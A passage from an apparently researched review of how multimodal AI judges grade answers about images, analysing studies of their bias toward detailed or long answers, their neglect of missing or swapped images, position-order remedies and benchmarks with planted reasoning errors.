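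They used Chen and colleagues' pairs, after correcting some of the human labels, and a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench. They had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair was more informative, based on helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, without seeing the image or considering accuracy. On a sample of 100 pairs from each benchmark, people agreed with GPT-4o's choice 91% and 94% of the time, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.88.

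The study defines three measures, each the difference between two accuracies. Accuracy here means the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that people preferred.

- Image reliance = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it
- Informativeness bias = accuracy when the preferred answer is the more detailed one − accuracy when it is the less detailed one
- Length bias = accuracy when the preferred answer is the longer one − accuracy when it is the shorter one

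GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged Chen and colleagues' pairs correctly 85.3% of the time when the more detailed answer was preferred, but only 26.3% of the time when the less detailed answer was preferred. Its informativeness bias is the difference, 59.0 points. Its length bias is 32.9 points, and its image reliance is 0.99 points (66.45 − 65.46).

A judge that tossed a coin would get half of the second group right, so GPT-4o did much worse than chance on it. Its overall accuracy hides this because of the mix of cases. The more detailed answer was the preferred one in about 68% of pairs, which gives:

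0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 66.4

This matches the reported 66.5% except for rounding. If the benchmark had equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the same judge, behaving the same way, would score (85.3 + 26.3) ÷ 2 = 55.8%. If the proportions were reversed, it would score about 45%.

| Judge | Right when the more detailed answer is preferred | Right when the less detailed answer is preferred | Informativeness bias | Length bias | Overall accuracy |
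|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 26.7 | 65.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 25.8 | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 9.9 | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 19.3 | 59.2% |
| *Always picks the more detailed answer* | *100%* | *0%* | *100* | | *about 68%* |

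*Results from Zou and colleagues on Chen and colleagues' pairs; the last row is a calculation. The judges date from 2024 and 2025.*

The overall figure is a weak test because, as the last row shows, a rule that always chose the more detailed answer would slightly outscore all eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.6%. The informativeness measure can also mislead if read alone. Phi-4-multimodal does no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash when the less detailed answer is preferred, and its bias is smaller only because it makes more mistakes on the other pairs.

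### Separating detail from length

More detailed answers are usually longer, so informativeness bias could just be length bias. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair with repetition or padding, without adding information. They kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so about three-quarters of it remained. The bias fell from 40.6 to 33.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B, an older open model.

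Length explains part of the bias, but probably not most of it. The experiment also made the shorter answers more repetitive, which would have kept the measured bias high if the judge penalized repetition, or lowered it if the judge rewarded padding. A further comparison could avoid this problem by using pairs of unedited answers that already have similar lengths.

### Whether detail deserves the credit

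Detail is often a merit. People preferred the more detailed answer in 68% of these pairs. The usual judging prompts also include depth and level of detail as criteria alongside accuracy, so a judge that favours detail is partly following its instructions.

Zou and colleagues argue that an unbiased judge should have an informativeness bias close to zero. This seems too strict. Suppose a judge can't tell which of two answers fits the image but has learned that people usually prefer the more detailed one. Its best strategy is to always pick the more detailed answer, which gives it the largest possible bias on their measure. Any judge that is sometimes unsure and uses detail as a clue will be more accurate when people prefer the more detailed answer. People have zero bias on this measure only because their own choices define which answer is correct.

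The result is still serious for grading answers about images. The human raters had the same criteria as the judges and also saw the images, and they preferred the less detailed answer in 32% of pairs. GPT-4o chose the more detailed answer in about 74% of those pairs. Across all pairs, it chose the more detailed answer in about 82%, compared with 68% for people.

It is unclear whether GPT-4o missed the errors or detected them and gave them too little weight. The park example suggests the latter, since the model read the image correctly when given a direct question about it. Zou and colleagues present several cases like this but don't report how common they are. One way to settle this would be to take every pair in which the judge wrongly chose the more detailed answer, give it the original question, and measure how often its own reply supports the answer it rejected. The judge needs better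 vision if its replies rarely support that answer, and needs to make use of the visual information it already extracts if they usually do.

The human labels have limits too. People may sometimes have preferred the less detailed answer because it was more to the point, not because the other was false, so the 26.3% figure doesn't measure success at catching perceptual errors. Detail can also mislead people. In one pair that Zou and colleagues relabelled, the recorded human preference was for an answer that counted 27 flags over one that said there were too many to count, although the image clearly shows many more than 27. GPT-4o also labelled the answers' level of detail in the test of its own bias. If it tends to label the answers it favours as informative, this would inflate its measured bias. That can't fully explain the result, because people mostly agreed with its labels and other judges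 also showed large biases.

### What removing the image shows

When Zou and colleagues removed the image, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only about one point, but by 3.2 points on VL-RewardBench, which they describe as more challenging. The judge LLaVA-1.6-34B did one point better without the images on Chen and colleagues' pairs. The researchers describe judges as "nearly blind to images".

But a small overall change can hide larger changes in opposite directions. Suppose the image raises a judge's accuracy by 10 points on the 32% of pairs in which the less detailed answer is preferred, and lowers it by 3 points on the other 68%. The overall gain is then only about 1 point (0.32 × 10 − 0.68 × 3).

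The judges seem to have used the images in this way to some extent. Their image reliance was higher on pairs where the less detailed answer was preferred, and their informativeness bias was up to 18.6 points larger without the image. These two results are equivalent, because by definition the increase in informativeness bias when the image is removed equals the difference in image reliance between the two groups of pairs. The image helps more where detail is misleading, but even with it, GPT-4o's accuracy on those pairs did not exceed 26.3%.

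### Remedies for order

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times, and otherwise called the pair a tie. This rule is safe but discards many verdicts when the judge is unstable. It would leave LLaVA-Critic-7B with a consistent verdict on about 60% of the chart pairs and XGen-MM with only about 21%. Zheng and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4 three sample judgments, which raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They warned that greater consistency may not mean greater accuracy.

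Another option is to average the scores from both orders, as *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) does for text-only medical answers. Suppose a judge adds one point to whichever rationale comes first, and C and B should score 3 and 2. With C first, the scores are 4 and 2, a difference of 2. With B first, they are 3 and 3, a difference of 0. The average difference is 1, which is correct.

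Averaging the scores from both orders works only if the bonus is the same in each. Rationale A already deserves the maximum of 5, so a judge can't give it an extra point. With A first, A and B get 5 and 2, and with B first they get 5 and 3. The average difference is then 2.5 instead of 3, so the right rationale still scores higher, but some of the bias remains. Randomising the order, as Ko and colleagues did on one benchmark, takes less computation but corrects the bias only on average.

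Xu and colleagues averaged rubric scores over several orders of the score options. Compared with repeating one fixed order ten times, using ten balanced orders improved the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 cases, by up to 0.083, and never clearly reduced it. The gains were clearest for judges that started with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%.

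*Autorubric* (2026), a text-grading framework separate from Jia and colleagues' *AutoRubric*, makes a separate call to the judge for each criterion, so the order of the criteria can't affect the scores. It also attaches a fixed value to each option on a multiple-choice criterion, so shuffling the options doesn't change their values. The judge may still favour a position in the list, and the shuffling has to average that out.

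None of these remedies affects a preference for length or detail. A judge that chooses rationale B over A because B is longer and more detailed will choose B in either order, so a researcher who uses the swap test to discard inconsistent verdicts will keep that verdict.

### Remedies for length and detail

Telling the judge to ignore length is the easiest approach, but it did not work for Chen and colleagues. Researchers can also match lengths by choosing pairs of similar length or by rewriting one answer. Choosing pairs may leave few to work with, and rewriting alters the answers the judge is supposed to grade. Matching lengths also doesn't control for detail, as the 44.6 points that remained for GPT-4o show.

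A researcher can also correct for length without rewriting the answers, by estimating how much a judge's scores rise with length and subtracting that amount. Statisticians call this regressing out length. Suppose scores rise by half a point for every 100 words, rationale A has 60 words, B has 300, and the judge misses B's misreading of the image and gives both 5. The correction takes 1.2 points from B relative to A, so A now scores higher. But a correct rationale of 300 words would lose the same 1.2 points, because the correction doesn't use the image. The correction would also be too large if scores rose partly because longer answers were better. To avoid this, the researcher needs an independent measure of quality, such as human scores, and should subtract only the part of the rise that this measure doesn't explain.

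Subtracting an estimated effect of detail would lower an answer's score equally for true and false details. A simpler way to improve the measurement of judges is to report accuracy separately for pairs where the more detailed answer is right and pairs where it is wrong, or to include equal numbers of both. This exposes judges that rely on detail but does not make them better at checking it. To check details, a judge has to compare each claim with the image or with a correct description of it.

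## Removing or replacing the image

Researchers can test whether a judge checks a rationale against the image by removing or replacing the image and comparing the scores. Zou and colleagues only removed the image, and only for pairs of answers. In April 2026, Lee and colleagues published a broader test, in which judges score one response at a time and the question can also be removed.

### Nine changes to the input

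The benchmark has 1,804 samples, each with a question, an image and a response. The images come from 29 existing benchmarks and include photographs, charts, tables, app screens and exam problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three new questions for each image. Human reviewers then picked the best one and rejected it if a reader could answer it without the image. Three models wrote the responses. Some are a single sentence and others work through several steps, so only some of the responses are rationales.

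A judge scores each response from 1 to 10, first with the original input and again after one of nine changes. The response itself stays the same. Lee and colleagues put the changes into three groups:

- Integrality: the image, the question or both are missing, so the score should fall.
- Congruity: the question or the image belongs to a different sample, so the score should fall.
- Robustness: the change should not affect how good the response is, so the score should stay the same.

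They use one formula for the first two groups and another for the third. In both, y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change.

Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) ÷ (y − 1)

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| ÷ max(y − 1, 10 − y)

Bias-Deviation divides the fall in the score by the largest possible fall. If a response scores 9 with its image and 8 with a black rectangle, the deviation is (9 − 8) ÷ (9 − 1) = 1/8, or 0.125. A response that already scored 1 can't fall further, so the formula leaves it out. Bias-Conformity measures how little the score changes in either direction. If adjusting the image's brightness lowers the same response's score from 9 to 8, the conformity is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. A higher value is better on both measures.

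A small Bias-Deviation doesn't necessarily show that a judge reacted to the image, because a rise in the score counts as 0 and doesn't cancel a fall. A judge whose score moved at random from 9 to either 8 or 10 would have a Bias-Deviation of about 0.06 without reacting to the image. The overall score, which averages all nine results, can also be well above 0 for a judge that doesn't assess the responses. A judge that gave every response a 7 would get 0 on the five changes that should lower the score and 1 on the other four, for an average of 0.44.

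### How the judges reacted

Lee and colleagues tested 26 models. They ran four of these both with and without internal reasoning (the steps some models write before replying), for a total of 30 sets of results.

| Group | Change to the input | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrality | Black image | 0.287 |
| Integrality | Empty question | 0.317 |
| Integrality | Black image and empty question | 0.547 |
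| Congruity | Unrelated question | 0.976 |
| Congruity | Unrelated image | 0.516 |
| Robustness | Description of the image added to the question | 0.856 |
| Robustness | Unrelated image added to a text-only task | 0.905 |
| Robustness | Image rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered | 0.835 |
| Robustness | Question or keyword printed on the image | 0.874 |

*Averages from Lee and colleagues. The first five are Bias-Deviation and the last four Bias-Conformity.*

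For a response that first scored 9, a deviation of 0.287 means the score fell to about 6.7, and 0.516 means it fell to about 4.9. The judges were far better at detecting an unrelated question, and even the weakest scored 0.869 on that test. They can evidently compare two pieces of text and lower the score for a mismatch, but most did much worse when the mismatch was between the text and the image.

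| Judge | Black image | Black image and empty question | Unrelated image | All nine changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 0.680 | 0.917 | 0.959 | 0.858 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.539 | 0.838 | 0.973 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.913 | 0.622 | 0.738 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.276 | 0.596 | 0.337 | 0.675 |
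| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (reasoning) | 0.177 | 0.412 | 0.529 | 0.655 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.420 | 0.452 | 0.647 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.373 | 0.250 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.296 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.223 | 0.208 | 0.566 |

*Selected results from Lee and colleagues. The judges date from 2024 and 2025.*

If both the question and the image were missing, Gemini-3-Pro would lower a response's score from 9 to about 1, while GPT-5.1 would still give it about 7.4.

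The judges' written comments give some idea of what went wrong. On a question about a running sum along a spiral of numbers, GPT-5.1 gave the response 10 out of 10 both with the image and with a black rectangle in its place. Its comment on the black-rectangle version claimed to confirm the numbers from "the spiral in the image", so it seems not to have detected that the image was gone. For another question, about figures in a financial report, the researchers replaced the image of the report with a photograph of elephants. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct recognised the elephants, but wrote that the missing report "does not impact the task's completion" and praised the sums.

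The robustness results are less clear, because some of the supposedly harmless changes could affect the correct score. Mirroring the image, for example, can change the right answer to a question about left and right. In a published example of an added description, the description is of a bald man in a café, but the image is a table of singers' vocal ranges. A change in the judge's score may be justified in such cases.

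### Reasoning, size and training

Internal reasoning usually raised the overall score, from 0.815 to 0.858 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.670 to 0.747 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, whose reasoning version scored lower (0.655) than its ordinary version (0.738). Of the six models tested with and without reasoning, five reacted more strongly to a black image when they reasoned, but only two reacted more strongly to an unrelated image. GPT-5.1 and o3, both set to high reasoning effort, did poorly with both kinds of image.

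Larger open models were not reliably better. Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters reacted less than the 7-billion version to a black image (0.082 against 0.141) and to an unrelated one (0.208 against 0.277). Its slightly higher overall score came from steadier scores after harmless changes. The larger LLaVA-Critic had the same weakness and scored lower overall than the small one. In the Claude and Gemini 2.5 families, the bigger models did better, but they may differ from the smaller ones in more than size.

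LLaVA-Critic and Prometheus-Vision are general models that researchers trained further to act as judges. Lee and colleagues consider them more reliable than one would expect from their starting models, but those models are not among the 26, so we don't know how much the extra training helped. It clearly didn't solve the problem, since LLaVA-Critic-7B, the best of the four critics, scored only 0.238 with a black image.

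### Should the judge abstain?

A judge may be wrong to lower a response's score when a black image replaces the chart. Rationale A is still correct without the chart, and the honest answer would be that the judge can't tell whether it is. But the prompt required a number, so a judge couldn't give that answer.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges, this time allowing them to answer "N/A" when they could not properly evaluate a response. GPT-5 mini answered "N/A" for 17% of all samples, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for 26% and LLaVA-Critic-7B for 6.5%. Excluding those samples lowered the overall scores slightly (for example, from 0.612 to 0.595 for GPT-5 mini). The researchers take this as support for their original design.

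These overall figures include the harmless changes, after which the judges almost never abstained. The separate results are more informative:

| Judge and change | Deviation when forced to score | Abstained | Deviation on the rest | Counting each abstention as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, black image | 0.111 | 8.8% | 0.123 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 mini, both missing | 0.337 | 87.3% | 0.148 | 0.89 |
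| Qwen3-VL, black image | 0.179 | 16.1% | 0.162 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL, both missing | 0.410 | 95.6% | 0.117 | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-Critic, black image | 0.238 | 4.9% | 0.146 | 0.19 |
| LLaVA-Critic, both missing | 0.420 | 20.1% | 0.238 | 0.39 |

*Results from Lee and colleagues; the last column is an approximate calculation that treats abstaining as a fully correct reaction.*

The objection holds when both inputs are missing. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL nearly always abstained when they could, so their low scores in the main test came largely from having to give a number. The same may be true of GPT-5.1's score of 0.200, but Lee and colleagues didn't give that model the option to abstain.

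That explanation doesn't account for the results when only the image was replaced with a black one. All three judges still gave a score at least 84% of the time, and the scores barely fell. The judges seem to have treated the missing image as unimportant when they had a question and a fluent response. This result matters more for grading rationales, because a judge in use always has the question.

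### Prompts that make the judge check each input

The same three judges also received different instructions. Defining what each score from 1 to 10 means made little difference, so the main results don't depend much on how each model interprets the scale. Two other prompts directed the judges to the inputs they had neglected. The first told the judge to examine the image, the question and the response before scoring. The second told it to break the question into separately scorable requirements, decide which of them depend on the image, check the image and the response against each, and then combine the results.

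| Judge | Original prompt | Told to examine every input | Step-by-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

*Overall scores from Lee and colleagues.*

The procedure gave LLaVA-Critic only a tiny overall gain, but it raised the model's deviation for a black image from 0.238 to 0.453 and lowered its average on the harmless changes from 0.87 to about 0.74. On those harmless changes, where scores should not move, they moved by about a quarter of the possible range, twice as much as before. Some of the model's stronger reaction to the black image may therefore be general instability. GPT-5 mini became more sensitive to the black image with less loss of stability. Its deviation rose from 0.111 to 0.372, while its average on the harmless changes fell only from 0.916 to 0.889.

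Qwen3-VL's gain is harder to break down because its published figures are inconsistent. The main results give it 0.210 for an empty question and 0.529 for an unrelated image, while the prompt experiment starts from 0.541 and 0.214 for the same conditions. The prompt experiment's two starting figures are probably swapped. If so, the overall rise to 0.726 is unaffected, but the procedure improved the result for unrelated images from about 0.53 to 0.63 rather than tripling it.

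### Noticing a black image and reading a chart

A judge could score perfectly on the missing and unrelated images by checking only that an image is present and on the right subject. These checks would not help with rationale B, where the chart is the right one and the judge has to see that the second bar reaches 50, not 60. A high Bias-Deviation is therefore not evidence that a judge can catch a misread number.

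A low average deviation doesn't prove that a judge ignores images, either. Suppose a judge reads the chart correctly and gives rationale A a 9 and rationale B a 3. With a black image, it can't tell them apart and gives both an 8. A's fall counts as 1/8 and B's rise counts as 0, so the average deviation is about 0.06. The judge seems to barely use the image, although it needed the chart to separate the two rationales. Its fault is that it scores too generously when the chart is missing.

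*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both 2026), that accept or reject short answers about images, with or without a supporting explanation. The statistic d′ measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily it accepts answers in general. When the researchers gave 11 of the judges blank images under four conditions, d′ fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition. Most judges therefore get some information from the image, but a plausible explanation still made them accept more wrong answers when the image was present.

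How much a judge reacts also depends on what replaces the image. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) gave nine judges rationales about charts, maps and other images. Four commercial judges changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the image was blank and in 57% when it came from another question. Four general-purpose open models showed the reverse pattern, with 24% for a blank image and 41% for one from another question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the extreme case, with 90% for a blank image and 33% for one from another question. Khanbayov and Kurban interpret this as a reaction to whether there is an image, not to what is in it.

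Lee and colleagues found the opposite for the same model, which marked responses down much more for an unrelated image (0.862 without reasoning) than for a black one (0.445). This is probably because elephants in place of a financial report are easier to spot than one bar chart in place of another. Tests of judges that grade chart rationales should therefore swap in other charts.

In an even closer test, Khanbayov and Kurban changed a single detail of the image. For charts, they altered one bar so that a false claim in the rationale became true, as if the second bar now reached B's 60. A judge that reads the bar should then change its verdict. Across all their judges and datasets, verdicts changed 41% of the time after such edits and 4% of the time after a harmless re-encoding of the image.

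An unchanged verdict does not prove that the judge ignored the image. On 22 map questions, Llama-3.2-Vision, a 2024 model, never changed its verdict after the map was edited. Its scores did move, by 1.7 points on average, but not across the cut-off between acceptance and rejection. With the original maps, it scored the sound rationale above one containing a false reading every time. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend also testing judges on unedited images, with the error in the rationale, because judges normally receive unedited images.

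## Planting errors in fluent reasoning

Researchers can also leave the image unchanged, plant an error in the text, and give the judge both a sound response and a flawed one. In the largest such test, the strongest judges almost always pick out a small planted error, but they usually choose a wrong explanation over a correct answer.

### How M-JudgeBench builds its pairs

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, March 2026) introduced M-JudgeBench, a set of 3,712 pairs of responses to questions about images. The judge has to pick the better response in each pair.

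The researchers started from 3,276 questions in seven existing benchmarks. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V) answered them repeatedly, at settings that made their replies more or less varied. All four wrote short rationales, and Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V also wrote long ones that included their thinking. GPT-4.1 then extracted the final answers and compared them with the known ones. From these responses the researchers built three tasks:

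- Comparing rationales (1,364 pairs): two rationales of similar length, one with the right final answer and one with a wrong one. They come from the same model or from different models.
- Length (1,610 pairs): in 650 pairs a short rationale faces a long one, and each kind is correct half the time. In the other 960, the correct response is a bare line such as "Final Answer: X" and the wrong one is a full rationale.
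- Planted errors (738 pairs): both rationales end in the right answer, but a model has inserted an error into one of them.

The rationales in a pair can be very similar. In one pair, GLM-4.5V wrote both rationales, which calculate a country's GDP from a table of national accounts. Both add up the components in a neat numbered list, but one leaves out the taxes and subsidies on products and so reaches 784,000 instead of 863,000.

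Most of the judges received a prompt with instructions to put the accuracy of the final answer first, not to prefer longer reasoning by default, and to reply with only the verdict.

| Task (number of pairs) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5, thinking | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-1.6-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rationales, same model (326) | 73.6% | 56.8% | 56.1% | 54.9% | 57.7% | 46.3% |
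| Short rationales, different models (297) | 87.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 63.6% | 66.7% | 47.8% |
| Long rationales, same model (337) | 70.0% | 58.5% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 50.1% | 48.5% |
| Long rationales, different models (404) | 72.5% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.4% | 54.7% | 46.9% |
| Short and correct against long and wrong (325) | 61.2% | 47.4% | 33.5% | 60.6% | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| Long and correct against short and wrong (325) | 74.5% | 72.0% | 79.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% | 45.5% |
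| Bare correct answer against wrong rationale (960) | 23.3% | 20.6% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 35.5% |
| Planted perceptual error (248) | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Planted logical error (238) | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| Planted incidental error (252) | 92.5% | 82.1% | 83.7% | 70.2% | 53.6% | 48.4% |

*Share of pairs in which the judge chose the better response, selected from Chen, Yao and colleagues. The number of pairs in each row is a calculation from the published percentages. The judges date from 2024 and 2025.*

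Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at judging pairs of short rationales when the two came from different models. Chen, Yao and colleagues suggest that pairs from one model are harder because the style offers no clues. That is plausible, but the two sets contain different pairs, and a judge can also do well on mixed pairs by favouring whichever model is usually right.

### Some judges prefer long rationales and others short ones

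GPT-4.1 was right 79% of the time when the longer rationale was correct, but only 34% of the time when the shorter one was. It therefore chose the longer rationale in about 73% of these pairs, although it was correct in only half. GPT-5 with thinking chose the longer one in 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 57%. Other judges chose the shorter rationale more often. GPT-4o chose the longer one in 46% of pairs, InternVL3.5-4B in 40% and Qwen3-VL-4B in 32%.

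A correction that takes points off long answers would therefore help GPT-4.1 but make Qwen3-VL-4B worse. Length may not be the only cause, since only two of the four models wrote the long rationales, and a judge that chooses them may be reacting to those models' style.

### A bare answer against a wrong explanation

The models did by far the worst on the pairs with a bare answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer in 23.3% of them, GPT-5 with thinking in 20.6% and GPT-4.1 in 4.4%, where chance would give 50%. These pairs make up a quarter of the benchmark and lower the overall scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.8% overall but 79.2% on the other 2,752 pairs, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.4% overall but 66.4% on the rest.

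LLaVA-1.6-7B had the best score on this task, 35.5%, but performed at about chance on everything else. It probably scored highest here because neither response influenced it much, so a high score on this task does not by itself show that a model is a good judge.

The strong judges' low scores also need careful interpretation, because these judges were grading questions they had got wrong. Chen, Yao and colleagues used a bare answer only where all the sampled models had failed to produce a correct rationale, and those models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. A judge in that position may well reach the same wrong answer as the rationale.

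Suppose the judge solves 10% of the questions, reaches the rationale's wrong answer in 60%, and gets some other answer in the remaining 30%, where it guesses between the two responses. Even with no preference for explanations, it will choose the bare answer in 10 + 15 = 25% of pairs, which is close to Gemini's result.

The same explanation fits GPT-4.1 less well. To score 4.4% this way, it would have to reach the rationale's wrong answer in at least 91% of the pairs. This seems too high, since there is usually more than one way to get a hard question wrong.

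The bare answer's lack of a rationale probably also counts against it. Under the five-point rubric for the bar chart, a bare "25%" earns only the point for the final answer, while rationale B earns 2 despite its wrong answer, so a judge that follows the rubric should prefer B. M-JudgeBench counts that choice as a mistake because its prompt gives priority to the final answer, but even that prompt says a response should not omit essential reasoning.

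Most judges also had little chance to work out the answer, because they had to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Some models can still reason internally first, which raised GPT-5's score from 9.1% to 20.6% but GLM-4.5V's only from 6.8% to 7.9%. R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think, two small judges that do write out their reasoning, scored 5.9% and 4.2%. The chance to reason is evidently not enough if the judge can't solve the problem.

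Length alone explains very little of the result. InternVL3.5-4B chose the shorter of two rationales 60% of the time but chose the bare answer only 3.5% of the time.

Two more comparisons on the same 960 questions would help separate the causes. In one, GPT-4.1 would choose between the correct and wrong answers without any explanations. If it still picked the correct one only 4% of the time, it would be favoring the wrong answers themselves. If it picked the correct one 30% of the time, the explanation would account for the difference. In the other, a person would write a proper rationale for the correct answer, so that both answers had an argument.

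The explanation would probably turn out to matter, as it did for the judges that Cai, Wang and colleagues tested.

### A planted error beside a clean copy

To plant errors, Chen, Yao and colleagues chose easy questions that several models consistently answered correctly. A GPT model then edited one correct rationale, changing a detail about the image, a step in the logic, or something incidental such as a spelling or a digit. It left the final answer unchanged. The judge compared the edited version with the original.

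Gemini 2.5 Pro, Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V with thinking chose the original in over 90% of pairs for all three kinds of error. A judge that misses the error can still choose the original by guessing, and a guess is right half the time. If a judge finds the error in a share d of the pairs and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is d + (1 − d) ÷ 2. On that assumption, GPT-4o found about 81% of the perceptual errors, where its accuracy was 90.3%, and about 40% of the incidental errors, where its accuracy was 70.2%.

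Some of the errors are also visible without the image. In one published example, a family tree shows how a disease is inherited, and the edited rationale turns an affected daughter into a son. The rest of the text still calls that person female, so a careful reader can spot the contradiction. In an example of a logical error, the picture shows a mitochondrion. The editing model added false details, such as that chloroplasts have three membranes, and qualifications like "under specific conditions". A judge might reject that version just for being wordy and hesitant.

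The clean copy also helps the judge by showing exactly where the two texts differ, and a judge that marks a single rationale doesn't have one. In Ai and colleagues' test, GPT-4o had no clean copy and correctly labelled fewer than one in ten visual errors. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 90.3%, because naming an error's type is harder than choosing between two texts. But the gap is so large that success on these pairs is a poor guide to how well a judge will mark a single rationale.

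*MMErroR* (2026) describes a more careful way to plant errors. Its reasoning chains contain errors in visual perception, use of knowledge, understanding of the question, or reasoning. The researchers left out questions too simple to need several steps, and people checked the chains in three rounds. At least two language experts then rated each chain for coherence, clarity, consistency and whether a reader could locate the error. Such checks should catch rationales that contradict themselves, as the one about the family tree does.

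The difficulty of the questions helps reconcile the three sets of results in M-JudgeBench. On the planted-error pairs, the judge can usually solve the question, both responses argue for the right answer, and one visible flaw determines which is better. On the bare-answer pairs, the judge usually can't solve the question, and only one response includes an argument. The ordinary comparisons fall in between, as do most of the scores.

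### Misreading the image or siding with the text

In the example of the invented park name, the judge could read the image correctly but still accepted a false description of it. Zou and colleagues concluded that models judge less well than their understanding of images would allow. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge via Perceptual Perturbation* (June 2026), Park, Choi and colleagues measured how often judges accept a false description despite reading the image correctly, and how often they misread the image itself.

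A model writes two altered versions of a correct response. In the first, it changes only the visual details stated in the response, such as a count, a colour or a position, and keeps the structure of the argument. In the second, it changes those details and also breaks the reasoning.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Flex-Judge-VL-7B (Ko and colleagues), two small judges from 2025, compared these versions with the correct response. They picked the correct response over 80% of the time when the other version had errors in both its visual details and its reasoning. Their accuracy was more than ten points lower when only the visual details were wrong. A judge can reject broken reasoning from the text alone, but when the reasoning is intact, it has to rely on the image.

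Park and colleagues then asked each judge the original question about the image directly. If the judge also got the question wrong, they attributed its bad verdict to poor perception. If it answered correctly, it could see what it needed but had still failed to mark down the false response.

| Judge | Scored the correct response higher | Failed, and also got the direct question wrong | Failed, but got the direct question right |
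|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

*Results from Park and colleagues, for responses in which only the visual details were altered.*

About 54% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failures and 60% of Flex-Judge's thus occurred on questions that the judge could answer, and better vision alone would not have prevented these failures.

This doesn't make vision the smaller problem. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 80% of the direct questions correctly. It would then have failed on about 21% of the pairs it understood (16.4 ÷ 80) and 70% of the pairs it didn't (14.0 ÷ 20). The real rates depend on how many direct questions the judge got right overall, which the published breakdown doesn't include.

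The group that failed despite answering correctly may also be somewhat too large. Park and colleagues count a tie as a failure, but a judge that gives both responses 7 out of 10 has not rated the false one higher. A model can also answer a question correctly once and misread the same image on the next attempt. Asking each direct question several times would show how much of the 16.4% comes from this inconsistency.

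Rationale B fits this test closely because its only error, misreading the second bar, changes the final answer. If a judge gives B 5 out of 5, asking the same model how high the second bar is would show why. A reply of "60" suggests that the judge also misread the bar, and "50" suggests that it read the bar correctly but didn't use that reading in grading. Park and colleagues reduced both kinds of failure by training a judge on altered responses.

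### Whether confident wording matters

B also states that the second bar "clearly" reaches 60. Several studies have looked at whether wording like this changes a judge's score, but they used text-only answers, summaries and research papers, not rationales about images. They mostly found that hedging lowers scores, while added certainty has little effect.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to text-only answers. People had checked whether each answer was correct, and the judges had a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were unaltered, 91.2% with added certainty and 73.7% with added doubt. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8% with added doubt, while GPT-4-turbo's hardly changed.

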